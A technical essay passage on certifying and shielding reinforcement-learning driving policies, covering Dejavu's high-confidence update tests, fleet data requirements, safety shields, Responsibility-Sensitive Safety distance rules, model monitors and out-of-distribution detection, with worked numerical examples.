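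where $g$ is positive if the solution behaves unacceptably. The probability is over the data, so the promise concerns how often the algorithm makes a mistake, and any one policy it returns is either acceptable or not. In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, the researchers adjusted the rule that sets a patient's insulin dose before meals. A standard algorithm often returned rules that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data.

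Transport researchers have adopted this approach. In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024), a new driving policy replaces the current one only if the lower bound on its performance, computed with the approximate resampling method, exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. *Hi-CoLA* (2026) uses operations data, without a simulator, to certify whether a policy for flexible-route public transport can be deployed.

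A company that updates its software every month must test each update, and the chances of a mistake add up. The 2015 paper gave an upper bound of $2\delta$ on the chance of ever approving a bad policy over $k$ rounds. Thomas (2017) corrected this to $k\delta$ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. With $\delta = 0.05$, the corrected bound reaches 1 at 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything.

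### How Dejavu approves an update

Dejavu, the method that Tangri and Calliess published in November 2026, keeps a single guarantee over an unlimited series of updates. Each round starts in the simulator, where the candidate trains from the current policy, with a penalty for moving too far from it. The software then freezes the candidate and calculates a weighted cost for every recorded trip:

$$X = \sum_{t<H} \gamma^t \min(w_t, w_{\max})\, c_t$$

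Here $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, and $w_{\max}$ is a ceiling that keeps $X$ within a known range. Tangri and Calliess use a discount of $\gamma = 0.99$ in their experiments. At ten decisions a second, this would give a crash one minute into a ride about 0.002 times the weight of a crash at the start. The fleet example below therefore uses no discount, which is possible because every ride ends.

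The next step bounds the average of $X$ by means of an imaginary bet. Divide $X$ by its largest possible value to get a number $Y$ between 0 and 1, and let $m$ be the cost limit on the same scale. A gambler starts with a capital of $K_0 = 1$ and bets, trip after trip, that the candidate's cost is below the limit:

$$K_n = K_{n-1}\big(1 + \lambda_n (m - Y_n)\big)$$

The stake $\lambda_n$ may depend on earlier trips but not on trip $n$. The capital grows after low-cost trips and shrinks after high-cost ones. If the candidate's average cost is at or above the limit, the capital does not grow on average, and by a 1939 theorem of Jean Ville, the probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. For $\alpha = 0.05$, the candidate passes when the capital reaches 20.

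Because the theorem covers the whole future of the bet, engineers can check the result after every batch of trips and stop as soon as it is good enough. With an ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval, repeated checking would give chance more than one opportunity to produce a pass. The promotion rule is

$$U_n + c_{>H} \le d$$

where $U_n$ is the highest average cost that the betting has not yet ruled out, $d$ is the cost limit, and $c_{>H}$ allows for costs after the recording stops.

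The last part of Dejavu is its error budget, which divides the total allowance $\alpha$ into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. These never add up to more than the whole, however many tests there are. With a total of 5 per cent, the first three shares are 2.5, 0.83 and 0.42 per cent. Later tests would soon become impossibly strict, so when a candidate passes, Dejavu carries its share over to the next test. This is valid because approving a safe candidate uses none of the allowance for mistakes. In an unbroken run of approvals, each test's allowance approaches about 65 per cent of the total. After a refusal, Dejavu can test the next candidate on the same trips, with an allowance it fixed before collecting them.

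Tangri and Calliess prove that the chance of ever deploying a policy that exceeds the limit is at most $\alpha$ plus the chance that the first policy was unsafe. The proof requires that

- costs lie between zero and a known maximum,
- no weight ever exceeds $w_{\max}$,
- nobody trains or chooses the candidate using the current policy's real trips or test results,
- the first policy is safe, either by construction or from a test on its own trips,
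- trips are independent, with the same starting situations and transitions throughout.

The third condition conflicts with ordinary engineering practice. A team violates it by studying last week's near misses, retraining the policy to avoid them and then testing the policy on last week's trips. To meet the condition, the team would have to set aside some trips that nobody looks at before the test.

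### Three experiments with a wrong simulator

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks, with 20 runs of each. They used a second simulator as the "real" environment and deliberately made the training simulator's predictions of it too optimistic.

| | HalfCheetahVelocity | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1 for each step | Spent above a speed of 3.21 m/s | Inside a hazard or next to a wall | Spent on ice |
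| Limit on discounted cost | 5 | 8 | 1.4 |
| Main difference from the simulator | Control gain 10–30% higher | Control gain 10–30% higher, one-step delay | Success setting 0.30–0.40 instead of 0.50 |
| "Real" steps used per run | 9.57 million | 8.65 million | 0.80 million |
| Average weight kept after the ceiling | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Dejavu produced an unsafe policy in no more than 10 per cent of runs, its total allowance, on all three tasks. The 2015 method was also safe but hardly improved its policy. CPO, which trained directly in the "real" environment, earned the most reward but frequently exceeded the limit. SPiDR, which penalises disagreement among simulators, stayed safe but earned less reward than Dejavu. Tangri and Calliess had first tuned SPiDR's penalty with trials in each "real" environment.

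The average weights in the table's last row weaken the result. They should be 1, and a lower average means that some weights hit the ceiling of about 2.7. The second condition of the proof therefore failed in all three experiments. This is dangerous because cutting a weight makes the candidate's cost look lower than it is. Tangri and Calliess give a formula for the largest possible error. If HalfCheetahVelocity lost the same fifth of the weight at every step, the formula would allow an underestimate of 20, four times the limit. The policies stayed safe anyway, which is encouraging, but the theorem does not explain why. Even with no failures, the twenty runs would show only that the failure rate is below about 14 per cent.

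### How many rides a fleet would need

The limits in these experiments allow frequent harm, so a few thousand episodes provide plenty of data on it. A fleet's crash limit is much harder to test. For the illustrative fleet of 500,000 rides a week, confirming a limit of two crashes per million rides with 95 per cent confidence takes three crash-free weeks, as calculated earlier, if the candidate drives. But a candidate with a true rate of one crash per thousand rides would crash about 500 times in the first week. Testing the candidate on data from the old policy's rides avoids that risk but takes longer.

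Suppose the candidate differs from the old policy in only 100 decisions per ride (ten seconds of driving), and in each is at most 1.05 times as likely as the old policy to choose the recorded action. The largest possible weight is then $1.05^{100}$, or about 131. In the worst case, all the candidate's crashes happen on rides with this weight, which the old policy produces 131 times less often than the candidate does. If the candidate crashes twice per million rides, the old policy would have only one such crash in 66 million rides. Ruling out that crash rate takes nearly 200 million crash-free rides, more than seven years of driving by the whole fleet.

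| Who drives, and how far the candidate differs | Largest weight | Crash-free rides needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate itself | 1 | 1.5 million | 3 weeks |
| Old policy, factor 1.01 on 100 decisions | 2.7 | 4.1 million | 8 weeks |
| Old policy, factor 1.05 on 100 decisions | 131 | 197 million | 7.6 years |
| Old policy, factor 1.05 on 200 decisions | 17,300 | 26 billion | about 1,000 years |

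These ride counts assume the best case. Dejavu limits the gambler's stake to about half the maximum, which doubles every count. If the candidate's true crash rate is one per million rides, half the permitted rate, the expected number of rides at least doubles again. A 15-minute ride has 9,000 decisions, and if the two policies' action probabilities differed by a factor of 1.05 at every decision, the largest importance weight would have 191 digits.

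Capping the weights at 2.7, as in the experiments, would bring the number of rides needed back to about 4 million. But the cap would give too little weight to the crashes that the candidate makes much more likely, so the test would miss most of the danger.

Small updates are a better solution. Five steps of 1.01 compound to slightly more than one step of 1.05, and at eight weeks each they take about 40 weeks instead of the single step's 7.6 years. However, every policy along the way has to be safe, and the five tests have to share the error budget. Dejavu's training penalty encourages such small steps. A better simulator still helps, because it produces candidates with more room below the limit, which pass sooner.

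*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that automatically sets how far a new policy may depart from a safe one. The method caps the ratio of the new policy's probability for an action to the safe policy's. It starts with a cap so low that the agent behaves almost exactly like the safe policy, then raises it as long as the risk estimated from reweighted safe-policy data, plus a margin, stays within the user's tolerance. In use, the agent samples actions and rejects some of them to stay within the cap. A candidate policy that is too risky is therefore moved closer to the safe policy instead of being rejected outright. Prinster and colleagues tested the method on tasks such as designing biological molecules, where moderate caution sometimes improved the results because the agent wasted fewer attempts on infeasible designs. They did not test it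 on driving, where the ratios multiply over thousands of decisions, so even a low cap on each decision can allow a large overall departure from the safe policy.

### The road has to stay the same

Dejavu's safety argument doesn't rely on a simulator, but it still makes the closed-world assumption. The road's transition probabilities cancel in the weights only if they are the same when the candidate drives as when the old policy drove. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh warned in 2015 that their guarantees are only approximate if the probabilities change, and Tangri and Calliess list changing dynamics as future work.

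Three weeks of trips in a dry September are weak evidence of how a policy will perform in November. Dejavu could correctly approve the policy from the earlier rain example on the September trips, even though that policy breaks its limit in a wet month. Large updates make the problem worse because they need seven years of data collection, and a street will change in that time. Trips are also not independent when a hundred cars cross the same icy bridge on one evening.

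Updating a fleet can also change the traffic its cars meet. When two of the fleet's cars met in the recorded trips, both ran the old policy, but after the update both will run the candidate. The self-play agents in Tartu, which learned among themselves who goes first, suggest that this could matter once a fleet is dense enough for its cars to meet often. A company could update a few cars first, but that would test the candidate only in a fleet where most cars still run the old policy.

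*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan et al., 2020) allows for gradual change. Its algorithm reweights each past episode to estimate how the old policy and the candidate would have performed in it, then fits a curve to each policy's estimates and extends both curves into the future. It approves the candidate only if the lower bound of the candidate's forecast is above the upper bound of the old policy's. This could handle brake wear, or a seasonal pattern if the data cover enough years.

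Chandak and colleagues exclude sudden jumps, so their method cannot handle cones that appear overnight. They also exclude changes caused by the agent's own actions, such as other drivers learning to exploit a cautious taxi. They explain that some restriction is unavoidable, because past data place no limit on future performance if the environment can change arbitrarily. Even limiting how much the transition probabilities change helps little. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, if the probabilities for each state and action change by a total of 0.001 between consecutive episodes, their bound still allows a policy's expected total reward to change by nearly 10.

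### Certifying the network or the training data

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) instead certifies a whole region of possible updates in advance. The method starts with a safe policy and a rule that labels an action unsafe if it could lead directly to an unsafe state. It lists every state with at least one unsafe action, then searches for an interval around each parameter of the policy network such that every network within those intervals still chooses a safe action in every listed state. To check this, it calculates how high and how low each network output could be when the parameters vary within their intervals.

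For a state with three safe actions, the check requires their probabilities to add up to more than 0.75. At least one safe action then has a probability above 0.25 and every unsafe action has a probability below 0.25, so the most probable action is safe. Training for a new task can then proceed as usual, except that after each update the software moves any parameter that has left its interval back to the edge.

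Anisimov and colleagues tested this on Frozen Lake, a grid where an agent must avoid holes, by moving the holes and retraining the agent. All the methods learned the new four-by-four grid perfectly. Back on the old grid, SafeAdapt's policy chose safely in every listed state. Ordinary retraining produced safe choices in 88 per cent of those states and a safe path in only 10 per cent of runs. A method that merely discourages changes to important parameters produced safe choices in 94 per cent of the states and a safe path in 60 per cent of runs.

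This guarantee holds with certainty and needs no crash statistics, but it covers only the old task. The proof does not rule out the agent falling into the new holes on the new grid. For a car, the guarantee could ensure that training for snow does not worsen behaviour on dry streets, if someone could list every dangerous state on a dry street. The proof requires finite sets of states and actions and a safe action in every listed state. It also requires the deployed policy always to take its most probable action. Dejavu instead needs a policy that varies its choices, because trips from a policy that never does so cannot be reweighted for another policy.

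Certification can also start with the training data. In *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026), a network learns from pairs of short clips, each pair labelled only with which clip is safer, and then scores whole recorded episodes. A labeller also judges whether each of 200 randomly chosen episodes exceeded its cost budget. The software uses these labels to find a score threshold above which, with 90 per cent confidence, at most a quarter of the episodes are over budget. If about 30 of the labelled episodes lie above a threshold, it qualifies only if no more than about four of them are over budget. The final policy imitates the episodes that score above the threshold.

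The guarantee covers only the composition of the training set. Haroon and Fleming measure the policy's cost but do not bound it. The policies stayed within budget on 12 of 15 simulated tasks, but the procedure could certify the data on only four. On the other 11, it issued no certificate and used a cautious selection of data instead. On Swimmer, one of those 11, the resulting policy had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20.

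## Checking each action while the car drives

A shield checks each action while the car is moving, whereas the methods in the previous section check a policy before the car drives. The safety proof applies to the shield, not the policy, so engineers can retrain the policy as often as they like without invalidating the proof. But they need a model that covers everything the car and its surroundings might do.

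### How the proof works

For a hard guarantee, the shield permits an action only if every state it could lead to is safe and leaves another verified action. Write $R(s,a)$ for the set of states that the software computes for action $a$ in state $s$. Krasowski and colleagues note that the proof is then a short induction:

1. The car starts in a safe state that has a verified action.
2. Suppose this is also true after $t$ decisions, and the car takes a verified action. The next state belongs to $R(s,a)$, so it is safe and has a verified action.
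3. The statement is therefore true after $t+1$ decisions, and so after any number.

Verifying an action depends on verifying actions in later states, so the software needs a way to end this chain of checks. It can compute a control invariant set in advance, which is a set of safe states that the car can always stay within by taking the right actions, under any disturbance the model allows. While the car drives, the software then only has to check that the next state will be in this set. Alternatively, it can check each action together with an emergency manoeuvre that would follow it, such as braking to a halt. The action passes if the whole sequence is safe and ends in a state where the car can safely stay. If the next proposed action fails the check, the car carries out the emergency manoeuvre verified one step earlier.

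Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards a stationary lorry 35 metres ahead. Its brakes deliver at least 4 m/s², so it needs at most 28.1 metres to stop. The policy makes ten decisions a second, so the car covers 1.5 metres per decision. The shield lets the policy hold the car's speed for four decisions, which brings the car to 29 metres from the lorry. A fifth would leave only 27.5 metres, so the shield brakes and the car stops with at least 0.9 metres to spare, however bad the policy is. A verifier that checked only one decision ahead would have detected no danger until the car was almost touching the lorry.

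### Replacement, projection and masking

Shields differ in what they do with an unverified action. For example, the policy might output an acceleration of 1 m/s² when the only verified actions are braking at 2 to 4 m/s².

- Action replacement discards the proposal and substitutes a verified action. This can be a fixed emergency action, such as braking at 4 m/s², or a random choice among the verified ones.
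- Action projection substitutes the verified action closest to the proposal, here braking at 2 m/s².
- Action masking removes unverified actions before the policy chooses. If a policy would hold its speed with probability 0.5, brake gently with 0.3 and brake hard with 0.2, and holding speed is not verified, the other two probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4.

Projection changes the policy's behaviour least, but it repeatedly produces actions on the boundary of what is safe. Krasowski and colleagues found that after a few corrections in a row, very few verified actions may remain, and that small numerical errors can leave the software with no solution. Masking is simple when the policy chooses from a short list, but they knew of no efficient general way to mask continuous actions, such as steering angles.

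The three approaches were compared on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and stabilising a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Each was run with five learning algorithms and ten random starting points per algorithm. No shielded agent ever violated its safety limits, even during training, while unshielded agents still violated them after training had converged. On the drone task, replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened least. Adding a small penalty for each intervention raised the average reward of both replacement and projection above that of the unshielded agents.

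Safety therefore did not reduce performance in this benchmark, but the conditions were favourable. The pendulum has two state variables and the drone has six, and the random disturbances came from the same bounded set that the verifier assumed. The benchmark tested shields whose model was right, and getting the model right is the hard part on a road.

### What the model has to contain

The induction depends on the real next state being in $R(s,a)$, which is guaranteed only if the model is conformant. If the model treats the lorry as stationary and the lorry rolls back two metres, the car hits it even though the software's calculations were correct. The verifier also has to start from the right state, so the car's perception must be accurate to within a known error.

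Reachability analysis computes all the states a system can reach. One version, based on the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, can handle sets of almost any shape, but the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Krasowski and colleagues report that it becomes infeasible with more than four. A car's position, heading and speed already take up four, so adding another vehicle to the model would exceed that limit.

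Set-based reachability analysis is cheaper because it encloses the possible states in a simple shape and moves that shape forward in time. A common choice is a zonotope, which has a centre $c$ and a matrix $G$ whose columns are the directions in which the state may deviate from the centre. If the safe states are those with $Cs \le q$, the whole zonotope is safe exactly when

$$Cc + |CG|\,\mathbf{1} \le q$$

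Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The term $Cc$ gives the centre's position relative to each boundary of the safe set, and $|CG|\,\mathbf{1}$ adds the most that all the deviations combined could move the state towards that boundary. For example, suppose the predicted gap to another car is 30 metres, and errors in speed and position could reduce it by 2 metres and 1 metre. The smallest possible gap is then 27 metres, so the action passes if the car needs 25 metres.

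Krasowski and colleagues list 18 studies that apply provably safe methods to driving, though few involved a physical vehicle. When one shield for simulated motorway driving can't verify an action, it tries random actions nearby and uses the closest one that passes. It also keeps an emergency action in reserve. Another shield uses projection, and its designers ran it both in simulation and on a small physical racing car.

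Engineers can check a model for conformance by comparing it with recordings and widening it until it includes everything the recorded vehicles did. The result covers only recorded behaviour, and widening the model soon makes it useless in traffic. If another car might accelerate at up to 8 m/s² in any direction, then in three seconds it could be anywhere within 36 metres of its expected position, which covers every lane of a motorway. Engineers therefore often settle for legal safety, which does not count unavoidable crashes that others cause.

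### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, turned a similar idea into rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They work at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. They point out that a car surrounded by others cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it, and that forbidding such situations "amounts to staying in the parking lot". They also reject purely statistical evidence, since testing their target of at most one death per billion hours would take about a billion hours of driving.

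RSS instead defines how each road user should respond to danger. A car is responsible for a crash only if it failed to respond that way. The four basic rules are to keep a safe distance from the car in front, leave enough room for cars alongside, treat right of way as "given, not taken", and be careful where something could be hidden from view. Under the third rule, a car with a green light still has to brake for another car stuck in the junction if it has enough distance to stop.

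The first rule has an exact formula. Suppose the rear car travels at speed $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The front car brakes at up to $b_{\max}$. During a response time $\rho$ the rear car may still accelerate at up to $a$, after which it brakes at no less than $b_{\min}$. The smallest safe distance, or zero if the result is negative, is

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

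The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers. It is enough to check the gap at the start and the end, because after the two cars' speeds match, the rear car is faster and the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

For example, two cars are travelling one behind the other at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s². At full acceleration, the rear car covers 15.25 metres while responding and reaches 31 m/s, then needs another 120.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 56.3 metres, so the safe distance is the difference, about 79 metres.

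On a wet road that halves both braking values, the safe distance is 143 metres. A car that still keeps 79 metres is no longer guaranteed to stop in time. In the worst case, it would hit the front car at about 58 km/h after the front car had already stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for different values on wet roads, ice and snow, but the car has to identify which ones apply before the front car brakes.

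The table shows how strongly the distance at 30 m/s depends on the assumed braking. The last column gives the traffic one lane could carry if every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly that distance.

| Rear car's braking (m/s²) | Front car's braking (m/s²) | Safe distance (m) | Time gap (s) | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 19 | 0.6 | 4,500 |
| 4 | 8 | 79 | 2.6 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 4 | 143 | 4.8 | 730 |
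| 2 | 8 | 199 | 6.6 | 530 |

Most of the 79 metres comes from assuming that the front car can brake twice as hard. The last row could apply when the rear car is still on a wet stretch and the front car has reached dry asphalt.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set these values. The limits on other cars describe reasonable behaviour, and a car may be physically able to exceed them. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car would need a gap of 90 metres, so with only 79 it might not stop in time. Under RSS, the front car would then be responsible for being hit from behind, even though the rule is meant to capture the everyday principle that the rear driver is at fault.

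### Causing no crash and having none

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim that a car following RSS may be involved in crashes but will never cause one. The forum post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* used RSS to argue that safety proofs can work in the physical world. It originally made the stronger claim that, if other cars obeyed the law, cars following RSS would "only have accidents if their sensors are incorrect".

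In the comments on *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a critic called this an obvious falsehood, arguing that a slippery road could make the car misjudge its braking distance, or the software could misread the road layout even with perfect sensors. The critic also objected that RSS did not mention pedestrians. The post's author replied that slippery roads are a matter for ordinary engineering analysis and that the RSS paper does cover pedestrians.

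The rules protect pedestrians, but how much depends on who has priority. On a residential street, pedestrians have priority, and the car must allow for a standing pedestrian setting off in any direction. For example, a pedestrian with a reaction time of half a second who accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s² can cover 50 centimetres before stopping, so the car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius. At a crossing where the pedestrian has a red light, the car has priority and may approach at normal speed. It must brake if the pedestrian steps out while it can still stop, but under the rules it is not responsible for hitting a pedestrian who steps out later. With the dry-road values used above, a car at 50 km/h needs about 35 metres to stop, so it would not be responsible for hitting someone who stepped out 30 metres ahead.

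The critic then accepted that the paper covers pedestrians, but objected that it assumes they follow the rules too, and real pedestrians don't always do so. The critic also pointed out that "have" and "cause" are different claims, and the author agreed and changed the sentence to say "cause". The revised post also makes exceptions for pedestrians who jump out in front of the car and for events such as lightning strikes, and its title now includes the words "modulo assumptions". The author still maintains that responsible driving is the right standard, because no car can avoid every pedestrian who runs into the road.

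The corrected sentence is still too strong, although the critic was right about the original and the author is right that nobody can promise zero crashes. On an unexpectedly wet road, a car can measure the traffic around it without error and still brake at only 2 m/s² when the rules require 4. If it then hits the car in front, it has caused the crash by RSS's own definition. In the same discussion, Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, raised the broader objection that nobody can prove safety in an open world, which the next section discusses.

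Sensing errors need separate evidence. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate their way of combining sensors. Even with perfect sensing, a proof that the car complies with RSS doesn't establish a crash rate, because it doesn't limit how often other people break the rules. Passengers and pedestrians can still be injured in crashes for which the car is not responsible.

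Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* page now includes a fifth rule that addresses part of this problem. The car must avoid an object that suddenly appears in its path, even if that means breaking a traffic rule, as long as it does not cause another crash. The post describes this as the most challenging rule and notes that the guarantee of not being at fault does not generally require it.

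### Checking whether the model still fits

A car can at least check whether its model has been right so far. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), use a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to verify a controller for a given model. They then generate two run-time checks from the proof. The controller monitor tests whether an action is one the proof permits. The model monitor tests whether the last movement fits the model's equations. If a car at position $p$ and speed $v$ accelerates at $A$ for $t$ seconds, for example, its new speed and position should be

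$$v' = v + At, \qquad p' = p + vt + \tfrac{1}{2}At^2$$

While the model fits the environment, the agent may choose only verified actions, and Fulton and Platzer prove that it stays safe during and after training. Once the model stops fitting, the agent may choose any action, because the proof no longer gives a reason to prefer the verified ones. In a variant of the method, the agent earns reward for returning to conditions that the model describes.

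The researchers tested the method on a simulated cruise control that follows another car. After 100,000 training steps, the shielded policy didn't crash from any of 12,848 starting situations, while an ordinary policy crashed from 10,492 of them. When the researchers added random errors of 2 units to the distance between the cars, with a probability of 5 per cent, shielded policies crashed in three to seven starting situations, depending on the amount of training. Larger disturbances raised the number of crashes to 41 for the basic method and 34 for the variant.

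These are low numbers for a broken model, but the monitor can detect a mismatch only after the car has moved, when it may be too late to recover. It also cannot detect a problem that has not yet affected the car's motion. For example, a car holding a steady speed on a wet road fits the equations for a dry one until it brakes hard.

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) addresses the first weakness by starting with several models, each with its own proof. The agent may take only actions that are safe under all of them, and the software drops a model when observations contradict it. Dropping models makes more actions available, so one version of the method favours safe actions that help tell the models apart.

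A car could have one model for dry roads and one for wet roads, using the braking values from the following-distance example. It would have to stay 143 metres behind the car in front until it braked firmly and slowed at 4 m/s², which contradicts the wet model. It could then reduce the gap to 79 metres.

Fulton and Platzer produce the candidates with changes that update a model and its proof together. One change adds a disturbance to the equations, and another turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle. In their cruise-control test, an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration. Over 1,000 training episodes, their earlier method had 204 crashes, while the new one had none and earned more reward.

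The proof requires one of the candidate models to be accurate throughout, and at least one action to be safe under all the remaining models at every step. If rain starts after the car has dropped its wet-road model, the right model is no longer available. Fulton and Platzer restore all the candidates when the car moves from one stage of a trip to another, such as from a junction to a pedestrian crossing, but rain can start partway through a stage. Restoring the models also doesn't help with anything that none of them included.

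### A filter on unseen obstacle layouts

Another approach is to rebuild the relevant part of the model from sensor readings at every decision. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) does this for a four-legged robot that walks between obstacles. Ten times a second, the robot measures the distance to its surroundings along 120 laser beams. For each proposed command, the software predicts what would happen if the robot then came to a stop. It checks the robot's clearance from each measured point at 20 moments over the next four seconds, for a total of 2,400 checks per command.

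The method combines these checks and several others into one number. If the safety margins are $c_1,\dots,c_N$, the combined margin is

$$-\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-\kappa c_i}$$

This value is never larger than the smallest margin, so if it is at least zero, every individual margin is too. The constant $\kappa$ controls how close it is to the smallest margin. With only one condition to satisfy, the software can project the command onto the safe set with a short formula. The whole calculation takes 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 30.5 milliseconds when the checks remain separate.

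Cinun and Hu trained the robot on five simulated maps and tested it on three new ones. The easiest new map resembles the training maps but has more obstacles. The medium one has narrower passages, and the hardest has obstacles of different sizes and shapes with even tighter gaps. They also tested some of the methods on a real robot, with 30 trials on each of two layouts. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot reached its goal.

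| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Real layout 1 | Real layout 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 34.2 | 20.8 | 17.4 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Filter without look-ahead | 69.0 | 48.4 | 33.8 | 56.7 | 16.7 |
| Look-ahead, slower calculation | 99.4 | 75.0 | 67.4 | not tested | not tested |
| SAFTER | 98.8 | 88.6 | 61.4 | 73.3 | 76.7 |

Checking whether the robot can still stop makes a large difference, as the lorry example suggests. The slower calculation uses the same look-ahead as SAFTER and did slightly better on the hardest map, so most of the gain seems to come from looking ahead rather than from SAFTER's formula.

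SAFTER has a safety theorem, yet the robot failed in 38.6 per cent of trials on the hardest map. In every failure, it hit an obstacle, fell over or touched the boundary wall. The theorem describes a simplified robot whose filter works continuously, while the real filter updates ten times a second and checks the stopping path only at intervals. Cinun and Hu also exclude errors in how the legs follow commands, hidden or moving obstacles, and arbitrary sensor noise. The failures must have involved conditions outside the theorem's assumptions, and they occurred among stationary obstacles, which are much simpler than traffic.

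The robot's training also had to account for the filter. Training normally improves a policy by estimating how a small change in its action would affect the result, and SAFTER includes the filter's correction in that estimate. When Cinun and Hu left the correction out of the estimate but kept the same filter running, the success rate on the hardest map fell from 61.4 to 6.2 per cent.

Removing the penalty for triggering the filter raised the policy's success rate to 76.2 per cent on the hardest map and 94.4 per cent on the medium one, but lowered it slightly on the easy one. Krasowski and colleagues had found such a penalty helpful, but they tested their agents in the training environments. A policy that learns to avoid triggering its filter in familiar environments may not be the best one for unfamiliar environments.

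### The price of caution

A shield can also prevent crashes by preventing useful driving. In Fulton and Platzer's first cruise-control test, the shielded policy never crashed, but it lost track of the car in front from 12,375 of the 12,848 starting situations, or 96 per cent, which is too often for practical use. It followed at a steady distance from the other 473. The ordinary policy did so from only 72, so the shield was not the only cause of the poor following.

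SAFTER's delays are much smaller. Its successful trips on the three new maps took 7 to 15 per cent longer than the unfiltered robot's. Its routes were slightly shorter on average, so the extra time came from moving more slowly. This comparison leaves out failed trips. The unfiltered robot failed far more often, so most users would accept the delay.

For a car on a motorway, the delay also depends on other drivers. A gap of 143 metres gives them room to pull in, and each one that does leaves the shielded car too close to the vehicle in front again. Under RSS, a driver who cuts in too closely is responsible, but the shielded car still has to brake to restore the distance, so in heavy traffic it could keep dropping back.

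One commenter on the forum post doubted that any shield could avoid this problem, arguing that it would either restrict the policy so much that the car could not drive well or permit actions that nobody could prove were safe. The post's author replied that most of the rules are simple to check, since a car that stays in its lane mainly needs a limit on its speed. This is convincing for following another car on a dry motorway, but less so for a busy junction, where the software has to identify who has priority and predict what each road user might do.

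Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overly conservative verifier may permit only trivial actions, such as standing at the side of the road forever. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require their rules to be useful as well as sound, meaning that a car must be able to follow them while traffic flows normally. The following-distance formula alone does not ensure usefulness. With the values from the motorway example, the minimum gap between two stationary cars is less than 40 centimetres, so a car can satisfy the rule by never moving.

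Standing still is not always safe either. Many of these proofs end with the car stopped, which is reasonable at the roadside. But a car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway at night is a hazard to everyone behind it, even if the driver who hits it would be responsible under RSS.

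## Recognising an unfamiliar situation and stopping safely

A shield protects a car only while its model covers what is happening on the road, so the car also needs a way to detect situations that neither the shield's model nor the policy's training included. Out-of-distribution detection estimates, while the car drives, whether the current situation is unlike the training data. If it is, a simpler fallback behaviour takes over, such as stopping at the roadside. In tests on simulated machines, detectors often warn too late or raise many false alarms, and events in San Francisco show that the fallback can also do harm.

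### What a detector measures

A detector scores how much each moment of driving differs from training. The simplest score is the distance from the current state to the nearest state in the training data. It detects extreme values but doesn't account for how one state leads to the next.

Other detectors learn to predict the next state from the current state and action, and use the prediction error as the score. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, describe a version called the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM). Several networks each draw several predictions $\hat s$ of the next state, and the score is the smallest error among them:

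$$z_t = \min_{m,k}\,\big\|s_{t+1} - \hat s^{(m,k)}_{t+1}\big\|^2$$

Here $m$ indexes the networks and $k$ indexes the predictions from each. The score is high only if none of the predictions was close to what happened.

Ice shows the difference between the two scores. A car travelling steadily at 50 km/h on an icy straight is in an ordinary state, so its distance score is low. If the policy then commands braking at 4 m/s², a model trained on dry roads predicts that the car will slow by 0.4 m/s in a tenth of a second, but it slows by less than 0.2 m/s. The prediction error rises, but only once the car is braking, as with Fulton and Platzer's model monitor.

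A detector can also use signals from inside the policy. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a method that checks for several unfamiliar observations in a row, together with high uncertainty about the next action. Consecutive unfamiliar observations are more worrying than a single one because the policy's errors can compound until it cannot recover.

Checking that a car is within its operational design domain does not replace any of this, because the car can be on an approved street in approved weather and still meet something its policy never learned to handle. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of software that reads traffic signs. If the car was developed for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside its domain, but a rare European sign is inside it, and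 the software may have had too few pictures of that sign to learn it.

### Two kinds of error

The software raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers have no examples of situations nobody has thought of, so they usually set the threshold using scores from ordinary driving, for instance at the level that 99 per cent of those scores stay below. This fixes the rate of false alarms but leaves the rate of misses unknown. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false alarms.

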